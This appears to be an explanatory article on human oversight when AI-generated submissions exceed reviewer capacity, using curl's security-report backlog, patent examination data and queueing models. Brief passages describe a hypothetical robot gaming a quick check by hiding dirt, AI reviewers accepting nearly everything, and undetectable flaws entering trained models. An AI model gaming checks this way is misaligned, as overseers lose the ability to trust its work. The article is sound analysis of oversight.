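# Oversight when AI produces more submissions than human reviewers can evaluate

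## How review works, and what patent examiners do

Patent offices, scientific journals and software projects rely on people to read each submission and decide whether to approve it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) review the code and experiments of their own systems in much the same way. The supply of skilled reviewers' time grows slowly, while AI has made applications, papers, code and reports much less work to produce. Oversight under high volume is the problem of keeping review reliable when submissions arrive faster than people can evaluate them properly.

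The free program curl, which transfers data over networks and has perhaps thirty billion installations, shows the problem on a small scale. Outsiders send its maintainers reports of suspected security flaws. In September 2025 a team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week, and each took from a few hours to several days to assess, according to Daniel Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.) Stenberg founded curl and works on it full time, typically fifty hours a week. By May 2026 more than one report was arriving every day, and he warned in *The pressure* (2026) that the backlog would grow unless the team cleared reports about as fast as they arrived. Over one weekend that October and the days that followed, about ten new reports arrived each day, roughly twenty times the pace of a year earlier. Sorting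 them took most of his week, he wrote in *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026.

Curl received a wave of fabricated reports, describing functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. But by October 2026 Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, called the AI-made reports "typically accurate and correct", if too wordy, so the team cannot throw them away. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, told an audience that month that better reports also take longer to assess. He quoted an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, sorting them would take an engineer 1,780 hours, most of a working year, not including time to fix anything.

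In November the curl project received an email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service it had chosen to join, run by the AI company Anthropic. Somebody had to read all 45 reports to sort them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. In the remaining report, an AI system proposed replacing correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability the report warned of.

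### Two errors, and what happens by default

A reviewer makes a wrong acceptance by approving a submission that fails the standard, and a wrong rejection by refusing one that meets it. An email filter makes a wrong acceptance when it lets a fraudulent message into the inbox, and a wrong rejection when it sends a job offer to the junk folder. If a tired curl maintainer had applied the change proposed in that backwards report, this wrong acceptance would have added a security flaw to code that had none.

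The detection rate is the share of faulty submissions that review catches. A proofreader who finds eight of the ten misspellings in a letter has a detection rate of 80 percent. Calculating the rate requires knowing how many submissions were faulty, including the ones review missed. The rate also doesn't measure whether reviewers accept sound submissions, so a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100 percent.

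Review systems also differ in their default outcome, which is what happens to a submission when the reviewer finds nothing to say for or against it. A charge on a credit card statement stands unless the cardholder disputes it. Scientific journals have the opposite default, since they do not publish papers that nobody has assessed. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reproduces a letter in which a journal's editors rejected a manuscript unread, explaining that submissions had risen dramatically and reviewing capacity had not kept pace.

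The kind of error a shortage of reviewers produces depends largely on the default. Hurried review lets bad submissions through if they are accepted unless a reviewer objects, while good submissions get lost if acceptance requires a reviewer's approval. At curl, when nobody reads a report, any flaw it correctly identified stays in the code.

### From filing to decision

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) grants a patent unless an examiner finds a reason to refuse it. In fiscal year 2024 it received about 527,000 new applications and granted about 365,000 patents, some of them on applications from earlier years. It had 8,944 examiners at the end of that year. These figures come from *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A patent generally lets its owner exclude others from using an invention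 for up to 20 years, so a mistaken grant can make other businesses pay for something that should have been free to use.

A patent application consists mainly of a specification, which describes the invention, and claims, which set the boundaries of the legal right the applicant wants. Applicants must also disclose the relevant prior art they know of, meaning the earlier patents, applications and publications against which the examiner will judge the invention.

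The legal scholars Frakes and Wasserman describe how the office then assigns an application to an examiner in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014). The office sends the application to an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen examiners who work in one technological field, and the unit's supervisor assigns it to one of them at random. Supervisors sometimes make exceptions, for instance when one examiner has a large backlog, but their reasons are unrelated to whether the invention deserves a patent.

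The examiner reads the application, works out what the claims cover and searches for prior art beyond what the applicant disclosed. The examiner doesn't need a search to find that an invention is of a kind that patents cannot cover, has no use or is inadequately described. Judging whether it is new and non-obvious requires comparing it with what the public already knew.

To reject a claim for lack of novelty, the examiner needs a single earlier patent or publication that covers the whole invention. If no single document does, the examiner can still reject the claim as obvious. The examiner starts from a document that covers part of the invention, looks for others that supply the rest, and then has to show that a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found it obvious to combine them. This last step makes obviousness rejections the most time-consuming kind, because the examiner can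 find the documents by searching but has to build a new argument for combining them for each invention.

A case about a hose clamp shows how an examiner's argument for combining earlier patents can fail. Hans Oetiker had improved his own earlier clamp by adding a hook that held it in position before assembly and came free when the clamp was tightened. The examiner found the clamp in Oetiker's earlier patent and a hook in a patent on plastic fasteners for clothing. The examiner reasoned that because garments commonly use hooks, someone with an unreliable clamp would look to the garment industry. The patent office's appeal board upheld the rejection because both inventions dealt with a hooking problem. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed it in *In Re Hans Oetiker* (1992). The court held that nobody had shown why a person trying to fasten a hose would look to clothing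 fasteners, and that the examiner could not take the idea of combining the two from Oetiker's own application. One judge added that the reason for combining documents need not appear in any of them and can come from what skilled people in the field know, which gives the examiner more room but also more to consider.

After the comparison, the examiner accepts or rejects each claim and explains why in a letter to the applicant, called the first office action. Most applications receive at least one objection at this stage. The applicant replies by narrowing the claims or disputing the objections, and the examiner then either allows the patent or issues a final rejection. Even after a final rejection, the applicant can appeal, as Oetiker did, or start again with a further application.

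Supervisors check every office action by a junior examiner. Senior examiners had more freedom until fiscal year 2026, when the USPTO told supervisors to check senior examiners' first office actions before mailing too, according to the agency's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025).

### Why an examiner without a reason must grant

US law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements. The examiner has the burden of showing otherwise, starting with a prima facie case, which is an objection strong enough to stand unless the applicant answers it. If the examiner has none, the applicant is entitled to the patent "without more", as the Federal Circuit put it in Oetiker's case. Judge Plager added in a concurring opinion that the patent also issues if the evidence for and against obviousness balances exactly.

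The rule has a sound reason, since an applicant cannot answer an objection that the examiner keeps private. Plager wrote that the examiner "cannot sit mum" while the applicant guesses. But the rule makes rejecting an application more work than granting it. A rejection takes a search, a comparison and a written argument that can withstand the applicant's reply. A grant can follow from a search that turned up nothing, and the file may not show whether there was nothing to find or the examiner ran out of time. An examiner who strongly suspects that an invention is obvious, but has no hours left to prove it, has to grant the patent.

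Frakes and Wasserman report that an examiner spends only 19 hours on an application on average, although the applicant may wait years for the decision. The 19 hours have to cover reading, searching, comparing, writing the rejection, answering the applicant's arguments and often an interview with the applicant's attorney.

Under more recent allotments, an examiner at grade 12 of the federal pay scale, the USPTO's baseline, gets about 19 to 35 hours per application, depending on the technology. The USPTO expects more output from senior staff, so a grade 14 examiner gets about 14 to 26 hours for the same application. Examiners spend roughly 77 percent of their 80 hours every two weeks on examining, which is enough for a grade 12 examiner to finish two or three applications.

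The office has also found it hard to add examiners. Excluding those who examine design patents, it had 8,255 at the end of fiscal year 2015 and 8,599 nine years later, an increase of about 4 percent, according to USPTO's *Patent Stats* (2025). In 2022 it hired 625 and lost 632.

### Too hard to judge, or too much of it

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to help people judge AI work that they could not evaluate well enough, or fast enough, unaided. The phrase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, where it mainly concerned the limited time available for evaluation. In their example, trainers would ideally reward an office-cleaning robot according to how pleased the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training example, so the trainers rely on quicker checks,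 such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by pushing the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested using a "limited oversight budget" for a few careful evaluations and learning from them which quick checks to trust. They also considered having a person approve an agent's risky actions, but noted that this fails if the agent takes too many of them or takes them too quickly.

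Later definitions emphasize difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) describes a process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, a definition that includes no human reviewer. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

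The two concerns call for different remedies. Work is too hard to judge if a reviewer would get it wrong even with unlimited time, and too plentiful if the reviewer would get it right in a few hours but does not have them. Adding reviewers of the same skill would solve curl's problem, because the team can judge any single report, but it would not help if nobody on the team could follow the argument.

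A shortage of time can look like a shortage of ability. Bowman and colleagues presented an experiment as a study of oversight of more capable systems, but only one of its two sets of questions called for specialist knowledge that the participants lacked. The other was about short stories of some 5,000 words. Any college-educated reader could have handled these questions in 15 to 30 minutes, but the experimenters made them hard by allowing only five. On both sets, people who could chat with an AI model did better than the model alone or people alone.

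Methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, are mainly meant for work that is too hard for people to evaluate. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

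### Patents as a test case

Researchers have studied patent examiners, who are unusually good subjects because of how the patent office works. The office keeps a public record of each application and its outcome, including refusals. Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million of these records, covering applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012. The office also sets each examiner's hours by a known formula, whereas few other institutions record how long a reviewer was supposed to take. Researchers can therefore compare decisions made with more and less time, and Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners grant patents more often when they have less time.

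Random assignment matters just as much. If supervisors gave the strongest applications to the busiest examiners, a high grant rate among those examiners would not be evidence of haste. Random assignment tends to even out such differences between applications. The assumption that assignment is random fits older data better than recent data, because in October 2019 the USPTO began phasing in a system that matches applications to examiners by expertise. A study of recent decisions would have to account for that change.

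Nobody knows how many errors patent examiners make. GAO reports that, by the patent office's own figures for 2023, 84 percent of patents met all four of the main legal requirements, which would mean about one in six was wrongly granted. By one estimate, courts invalidate around 40 percent of the patents challenged before them. But few patents reach a court, and those that do may be worse than average, since a company accused of infringing a strong patent will often pay for a licence instead of fighting. Neither figure gives the share of bad applications that examiners catch, because that also depends on how many bad ones they stopped.

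Patents also differ from AI output in ways that limit how far the findings apply. Applicants pay fees, and the office can raise them to fund more examining time, which curl's maintainers can't do. An examiner works in a familiar field and applies a legal standard that changes slowly, while a reviewer of AI-written code may face a new kind of mistake with every new model. A bad patent can still be challenged in court, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that when a flaw in AI research work gets into a trained model, removing it requires retraining the model, and that the flaw may be impossible to detect.

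## When submissions outgrow reviewers: load, capacity and queues

The workload of a reviewing institution depends on how many submissions arrive and how long each one takes. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, turns this into a condition for proper review:

V × L ≤ C

Volume (V) is the number of submissions that arrive in a period. Per-item load (L) is the reviewer time one submission needs at the depth the institution requires. Review capacity (C) is the number of reviewer hours available in that period for work at that depth.

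An office with 100 reviewers who each review for 1,600 hours a year, about as long as a US patent examiner spends examining, has a capacity of 160,000 hours a year. If each submission needs 20 hours, the office can decide 8,000 a year.

Now suppose 9,100 arrive. They need 182,000 hours, or 22,000 more than the office has. If the reviewers keep spending 20 hours on each submission, the backlog grows by 1,100. If they decide all 9,100, the average time per submission falls to 17.6 hours. Applicants notice a growing backlog because they have to wait. The loss of 2.4 hours per review is much harder to notice, because an office that decides 9,100 submissions instead of 8,000 appears more productive.

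Per-item load can also grow while volume stays the same. A patent application with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited documents takes far more work than one with three claims and ten pages. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 European applications in which those with more claims took longer to examine. Naito also suspects that AI-written text takes longer to review, because a reviewer who doesn't know where a statement came from has to work out whether it reports a measurement or a guess. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. At curl, Stenberg found that better reports took longer to assess, so L would rise as quality improved.

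### Errors that slip through

Overload matters most for the number of bad submissions that get approved. If p is the share of submissions that are faulty and d is the detection rate, the expected number of wrong acceptances is

V × p × (1 − d)

Suppose 1,000 submissions arrive, 10 percent are faulty, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the faulty ones. Then 10 of the 100 faulty submissions get through. If volume rises to 10,000 with the same share faulty, and the hurried reviewers catch only 70 percent, 300 of the 1,000 faulty submissions get through. Wrong acceptances have grown thirtyfold while volume has grown tenfold. If reviewers had still caught 90 percent, 100 would have got through.

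The number of faulty submissions caught has meanwhile risen from 90 to 700. As Naito points out, an institution learns from the errors it finds, so the managers of this office could conclude from their records that review was working better than ever.

Better AI does not necessarily reduce the number of errors. In Naito's example, AI speeds up development and an agency receives three times as many applications. Better screening halves the error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. Whether the public is worse off depends on the value of the additional good applications, which the formula leaves out.

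The formula also leaves out wrong rejections, which are the main harm from overload at a journal, where the default is not to publish. The fall in detection from 90 to 70 percent is invented for the example. The formula doesn't show how the detection rate actually depends on a reviewer's time, so researchers have to measure this in each institution.

### How long submissions wait

When an overloaded office keeps up its standards, submissions wait longer. The operations researcher John Little proved in 1961 that, in a stable queue, the average number of items waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by their average wait. Little's law holds for almost any queue, whatever order the reviewers work in. Dividing the backlog by the arrival rate therefore gives the average wait. If an office receives and decides 8,000 submissions a year and has 4,000 waiting, the average wait is six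 months.

The law works fairly well even for an office whose backlog is changing. In *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, Squires (2026), the agency's director, told Congress that it received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025 and ended the year with about 788,000 unexamined. Dividing the second number by the first gives a wait of 20 months. The average wait for a first office action was 22 months in February 2026, partly because examiners were working through the oldest applications.

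Submissions can wait a long time even where capacity is sufficient on average, because they arrive in bursts and some take much longer than others. Queueing theorists call the share of capacity in use the utilisation, written ρ. In their simplest model, a single reviewer handles submissions that arrive at random and vary widely in length. The average time from arrival to decision is then

service time / (1 − ρ)

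where the service time is how long the review itself takes. At 80 percent utilisation a submission takes 5 times its service time, so a 20-hour review is finished after 100 working hours. At 95 percent it takes 20 times as long, or 400 working hours. The reviewer has less than a fifth more work than before, but the wait has quadrupled, because only spare time can clear a pile-up and the spare time has shrunk from 20 percent to 5 percent. At 100 percent the formula divides by zero, and the backlog grows without limit.

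Submissions move much faster through a large team that shares one queue. With 100 interchangeable reviewers at 95 percent utilisation, the same model gives an average of about 22 hours instead of 400, because somebody is nearly always about to finish. But skilled reviewers are rarely interchangeable. A patent examiner works through applications in one field, and a journal may know only a few people who can judge a particular paper. Queues for these specialists are closer to the single reviewer's, and a small rise in volume can make them much longer.

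### Load that compounds and staff that doesn't

Naito then proves that hiring at a steady pace cannot keep up with compound growth. If the total load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed number of hours, load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. Capacity grows this way when an office adds the same number of reviewers each year.

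Let g be the yearly growth rate of load, a the capacity added each year as a share of the original capacity, and s the original capacity divided by the original load. Load reaches capacity after t years, where

(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

An office might start with twice the capacity it needs and add 10 percent of its original staff every year. If load grows by 30 percent a year, the office runs out of capacity in a little under four years.

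Solving for t shows why extra staff helps so little:

t = [ln s + ln(1 + a × t)] / ln(1 + g)

The time until load exceeds capacity grows only with the logarithm of capacity, but it is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate of load. At 30 percent growth, load doubles every 2.6 years, so an office that doubles its capacity once and then stops hiring gains 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in load adds only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15 percent nearly doubles the time an office has left without further hiring. This is why Naito favours limits on how much material enters review.

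The proof is sound, but it holds only under its assumptions. Naito calls the constraint an "uncalibrated hypothesis" and draws the numbers for a computer simulation from assumed ranges. In that simulation, institutions start at 10 to 50 percent of their capacity, and the median institution that relies on hiring and training runs out of capacity in year five. The US patent office already has hundreds of thousands of unexamined applications, so it has no such spare capacity.

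Load also probably won't compound for long. If every scientist who adopts AI writes 50 percent more papers, volume rises by half as adoption spreads and then levels off, so a single 50 percent increase in capacity would match it. Naito accepts that the measured gains are one-time increases, and estimates that they could produce growth of 10 to 27 percent a year during the few years in which adoption spreads. But new models can start another round of growth. Naito cites a count showing that mathematics submissions to the preprint server arXiv were 33.5 percent higher from January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

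### When capacity compounds too

Naito also works out what happens if capacity grows by a fixed percentage each year. Load then overtakes capacity only if it grows faster. If the office starts with twice the capacity it needs, and load grows 30 percent a year while capacity grows 25 percent, load overtakes capacity after almost 18 years.

A large AI conference has managed faster growth than that, at least for a year. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 members, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The committee could grow this fast because people who write papers can also review them, and the submissions had 75,000 authors. But capacity may not have tripled, because C counts hours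 of review at the required depth and at least two-thirds of the members must have been new to the committee.

The conference also used an AI system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to review all 22,977 papers that met the submission rules, which took less than 24 hours. Each paper also had at least two human reviewers. At that speed, the quality of reviews matters more than the number a system can produce. Verma had earlier asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that had accepted under a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all the manuscripts, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. A reviewer that accepts everything catches no bad submissions, however fast it works. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the result shows the risk of using untested AI reviewers more than it shows how well current ones perform.

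Naito objects that if AI checks AI, somebody must then check the checker. A person who is accountable for each decision and relies on an unverified AI reviewer is certifying something nobody has reviewed. This objection is strong where the rules require a person to have examined every submission, but weaker where an institution only needs to know how often the AI reviewer goes wrong. People can estimate that from a sample, which must be large if faults are rare but doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of submissions. So capacity can compound where people can measure an AI reviewer's detection rate, but C still means human hours where they can't, or where the law requires a human judgment on each case.

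### More papers, and fewer clues to their quality

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured how scientists' output changes when they start writing with AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To recognise AI-assisted writing, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the wording of the rewrites with that of the human originals. They counted each author as adopting AI from the first paper with wording typical of AI, then compared that author's output before and after adoption with the output of similar authors who had not adopted it.

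Adopters posted 36.2 percent more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was 52.9 percent on bioRxiv, for biology, and 59.8 percent on SSRN, for the social sciences, law and the humanities. It was largest, up to 89.3 percent, for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, and as little as 23.7 percent for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This pattern suggests that part of the extra reading for reviewers comes from scientists who had sound research to report but found it laborious to write in English.

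Writing quality has also become a less reliable guide for editors deciding which papers deserve time. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. They saw the same reversal in the scores that expert reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Good writing used to help editors guess which papers to spend time on, though it never proved that the research was good. Editors who can no longer trust that guess must either read more of each paper, which raises the per-item load, or make more mistakes.

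None of this proves that AI caused the increase in output. A scientist who is about to write several papers has more reason to try an AI tool, and more chances to be detected using one. The detector also misses people who heavily edit the AI's text. The data end in June 2024, before models could do much of the research as well as the writing, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

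A backlog can also form before papers reach reviewers. If AI helps scientists come up with hypotheses faster than they can test them, untested hypotheses accumulate, because speeding up one stage of research only sends more work to the next.

### Patent filings in Japan and the United States

Patent filings rose most sharply in Japan. The Japan Patent Office received 30,507 applications in November 2025 and 82,188 in December, according to its *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). The December total was 2.7 times that of December 2024, an increase of about 51,600 applications.

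Most of the excess applications in December probably came from within Japan. Applications filed directly with the Japan Patent Office rose from 233,967 in 2024 to 286,306 in 2025, while those filed through the international system fell slightly (JPO, 2026). Filings from China grew by fewer than 900 over the year, based on the EU-Japan Centre's *2026 JPO Status Report* (2026). Japanese applicants accounted for 80.3 percent of the year's total, according to Jones Day's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026). That leaves about 70,600 applications from abroad for the whole year. Foreign applicants could have produced most of the December excess only if they had filed very little in the other eleven months.

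The names of the December applicants are not yet public. Patent offices generally keep applications secret for 18 months, so most of these should appear by about June 2027. A single company can file on a large scale. The Japanese technology group SoftBank has nearly 3,000 published families of patents on generative AI, almost all from 2024 and 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026). But those applications are earlier, and a patent about AI need not have been written by AI, so they are not evidence of who filed in December.

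The evidence that AI drafted the December applications is thin. Naito cites a Japanese trade magazine that linked the surge to AI tools that make drafting cheaper. Herrera and Criado, who work at a Spanish patent firm, write in *AI and the patent system* that mass drafting by AI is a theory gaining ground in the absence of a convincing official explanation. They add that Spain's patent office has noticed more applications that it suspects AI wrote. Applicants probably could not have prepared 50,000 extra applications by hand in a month, but they could have written them over a longer period and filed them together.

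The surge did not last. From January to March 2026 the office received 77,718 applications, only 0.3 percent more than in the same months of 2025 (JPO, 2026). The surge also did not immediately give examiners more work, because in Japan an examiner takes up an application only after somebody requests examination and pays a separate fee. Requests rose by just 6.2 percent in December, to 19,914, and fell by 3.1 percent in the following three months. According to JPO, applicants eventually requested examination for about 73 percent of the applications filed in 2018, and for a quarter of that year's filings they waited until the third year.

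If applicants request examination of the extra December filings at the same rate, examiners will have about 37,700 more applications to examine. That is about 17 percent of the 217,395 first actions Japanese examiners issued in 2025, down from 232,968 in 2024 (JPO 2026). Herrera and Criado estimate that 50,000 extra applications would take 25,000 hours, but they allow only 30 minutes for each, and at 20 hours each the total would be a million hours. The load could also be much smaller, because applicants who filed in bulk may not want to pay to have every application examined.

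Elsewhere, patent filings show no comparable surge. German applications rose by 4.7 percent in 2025, to 62,050, according to heise online's *Patent Boom 2025*. In the United States, Squires put the growth in new filings at 2 percent for fiscal year 2025. That count is narrower than GAO's, since it implies about 466,000 applications for fiscal year 2024 instead of 527,000. *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026), from the data company IFI CLAIMS, reports a 9 percent fall over the calendar year. Easier drafting has evidently not been enough to cause a surge everywhere.

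But an office can become overloaded without a surge. The number of US examiners rose by about 4 percent in nine years, less than half a percent a year. If it kept rising at that rate while filings grew by 2 percent a year, and each filing took as long to examine as before, an office that began with 10 percent more capacity than it needed would have no spare capacity after about six years.

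## What happens when patent examiners get less time

Most institutions cannot measure how quickly the detection rate falls when reviewers have less time, because managers rarely cut review time without changing something else too. The US patent office comes close to doing this when it promotes examiners. With each promotion, it cuts the hours an examiner gets per application by 10 to 15 percent, because it assumes better examiners work faster.

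Frakes and Wasserman treated these promotions as an experiment in a study they first circulated in 2014 and published in 2017. They followed individual examiners through their careers to see what changed when the examiners got less time.

### Half the time, more patents

In the period Frakes and Wasserman studied, an examiner of artificial intelligence patents had 45.1 hours per application at grade 7 of the federal pay scale (GS-7) and 23.4 at GS-14. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allotment fell from 19.7 hours to 10.2. The last two columns of the table show how much the grant rate rose, in percentage points, compared with the same examiners' rate at GS-7.

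| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate | Rise with years of experience held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
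| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

To get these figures, Frakes and Wasserman obtained staff lists under the Freedom of Information Act and matched about 9,000 examiners to the 1.4 million applications they had decided. They then fitted a model whose basic form is

grant = examiner + year + grade + error

"Grant" is 1 if the examiner allowed the patent and 0 otherwise. The examiner term, called a fixed effect, accounts for an examiner's constant traits, such as a lenient temperament. The year term accounts for changes that affected the whole office. The grade term measures how the same examiner's decisions differ between grades. Supervisors assign applications within a unit almost at random, so a promotion should not bring an examiner better applications.

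Examiners granted 68 percent of applications over the whole period, so a rise of 19 points is large. The estimate falls to 14 points after adjusting for the applicant's size, the time the application was pending and trends in each technology, and to 9 points among examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14 during the study. Halving the time therefore raised the grant rate by between 9 and 19 points. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner.

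Examiners also searched less. In the patents they granted, the share of cited prior art that came from the examiner instead of the applicant fell by 4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, from an average of about 55 percent. The share of all rejections based on obviousness, the ground that takes the most work, fell by a similar amount. Rejections that need no search, made because an invention is useless or of a kind that patents cannot cover, did not fall.

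These figures give a rough idea of how the detection rate responds to time. If having less time only makes examiners grant more faulty applications, the rise in the grant rate equals the fall in the detection rate multiplied by the share of applications that are faulty. If, for illustration, half of all applications were faulty, halving the time would lower the detection rate by 18 to 38 percentage points.

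The first hours cut may do less damage than later ones. With experience held constant, cutting the time of an examiner who handles artificial intelligence applications from 45 hours to 35 was associated with a rise of only 1.6 points in the grant rate. Cutting it from 35 hours to 23 was associated with a further rise of 9.2 points. An office that gives its examiners generous time might therefore lose little by trimming it at first. But the data are weakest for the lower grades, where most examiners are promoted within a year and Frakes and Wasserman can hardly separate the effect of having less time from that of learning the job.

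### Experience, selection and supervision

A promotion changes more than the time an examiner gets. Promoted examiners usually have more experience, the office has chosen them, and at the higher grades they work more independently. Any of these differences could raise the grant rate.

Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners and found that their grant rates rose by about 8 percentage points after the first two years, stayed there until the fifth year, and then declined to their starting level after 14 years. Experience had seemed a likely cause of higher grant rates because Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat reported in 2012 that longer-serving examiners grant more patents. Their study covered about 10,000 applications filed in January 2001 and had no data on promotions. As Frakes and Wasserman point out, it mostly compared different examiners at one moment, so the pattern could have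 arisen because strict examiners tend to quit. Frakes and Wasserman found the same steady rise when they compared examiners with one another, but not when they followed individuals.

Grant rates jumped at promotion and then drifted down within each grade. Among examiners who stayed at GS-14, the rate was 2 percentage points lower by their fifth or sixth year there than on arrival, and 7 points lower from the ninth year. Growing laxer with age wouldn't explain this pattern, because examiners' grant rates would then have kept rising between promotions. Pay doesn't explain the jumps either, since grant rates don't climb when examiners get raises within a grade.

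The examiner fixed effect accounts for the possibility that the office promotes lenient people, but not for a change in the applications themselves. Frakes and Wasserman therefore checked something examiners cannot influence, whether the applicant was a large organisation. The share of large applicants rose by about 4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-11 and was flat from GS-12 upwards. Assignment may be less random for beginners, which is another reason to put more trust in the results for senior staff.

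The most serious rival explanation is that promoted examiners are supervised less. Examiners gain the right to sign first office actions alone within GS-13, and to sign everything at GS-14. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no such right, but supervisors might informally relax their checks as examiners advance. Frakes and Wasserman reply that obviousness rejections fell most, as expected if examiners were short of time. But an examiner who merely wanted less work would also drop the most laborious rejections first. Their stronger reply is that, to produce the pattern within grades, supervisors would have to relax on the day of a promotion and then grow gradually stricter for years, which is hard to believe.

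### Are the additional patents bad ones?

Examiners who grant more patents when they have less time don't necessarily make more mistakes. If examiners with plenty of time tend to reject good applications, giving them less time would reduce those errors. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners who have enough time usually decide correctly. Testing this assumption requires a measure of whether a patent is valid, but courts rule on few patents, so researchers rely on indirect signs.

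One sign of a patent's validity is whether its owner renews it, which requires paying fees about four, eight and twelve years after the grant. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 22 percentage points less likely to survive the first fee than those they granted at GS-7, and 42 points less likely to survive the second. But renewal depends on what the patent is worth to its owner, who may let a valid patent lapse because the product failed or renew an invalid one because it deters competitors.

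The 42-point fall in renewals is also too large to come from the additional patents alone. The published figures imply a grant rate of roughly 73 percent at GS-14. If 19 of those 73 points are additional grants, they make up about 26 percent of the patents, so the renewal rate could have fallen by only about 26 points even if the owners had abandoned all of them. Something else must also have lowered renewals, which makes the size of the fall a poor guide to how many of the additional patents were bad.

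Citations by later patents, a common sign of an invention's importance, are even weaker evidence. They rose as examiners advanced to GS-11, then fell about 6 percent by GS-14, returning to roughly their GS-7 level.

The most informative sign that a US patent may be invalid is that the European Patent Office refused to patent the same invention. Companies often seek protection for one invention in several places, so researchers can compare the two offices' decisions. The European office applies broadly similar standards but spends more on each application, and its examiners work in teams.

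In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman applied this test to 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to win approval at both foreign offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners. If about a quarter of the GS-14 patents would not have been granted at GS-7, that quarter would have to be about 27 points less likely than the rest to succeed abroad to account for the difference. That is a large gap, but many of these additional patents could still be for sound inventions.

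A foreign refusal can also reflect a stricter standard. *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* compares applications for the same inventions at the five largest patent offices to separate strict standards from mistakes. It concludes that each office, judged by its own standard, grants fewer than 10 percent of its patents by mistake. But a difference in standards would affect the patents of junior and senior examiners alike, so it cannot explain why US decisions diverge further from foreign ones as US examiners get less time.

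There is less evidence that rushed examiners wrongly reject applications. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, notes that applicants are no more likely to appeal a rejection when the examiner was short of time. This is consistent with the patent office's default of granting applications.

Some of the harm may not show up in the grant rate, because an examiner with more time might grant the same patent but first make the applicant narrow the claims. Feng and Jaravel argue in *Crafting IP* that examiners affect a patent's later value and citations mainly by shaping the patent, rather than by choosing which applications to allow. They also found that companies that buy patents to sue over them overwhelmingly choose ones granted by lenient examiners.

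### Drug patents before and after a promotion

In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), Frakes and Wasserman looked more closely at drug patents, for which they had the exact day each examiner was promoted. A drug company usually patents the active ingredient first and adds secondary patents later, for instance on a dose or a slow-release tablet. The Food and Drug Administration lists these patents in a register called the Orange Book. A company that wants to sell a cheaper generic version must wait for the listed patents to expire or challenge them, so one invalid secondary patent can keep a drug expensive for years.

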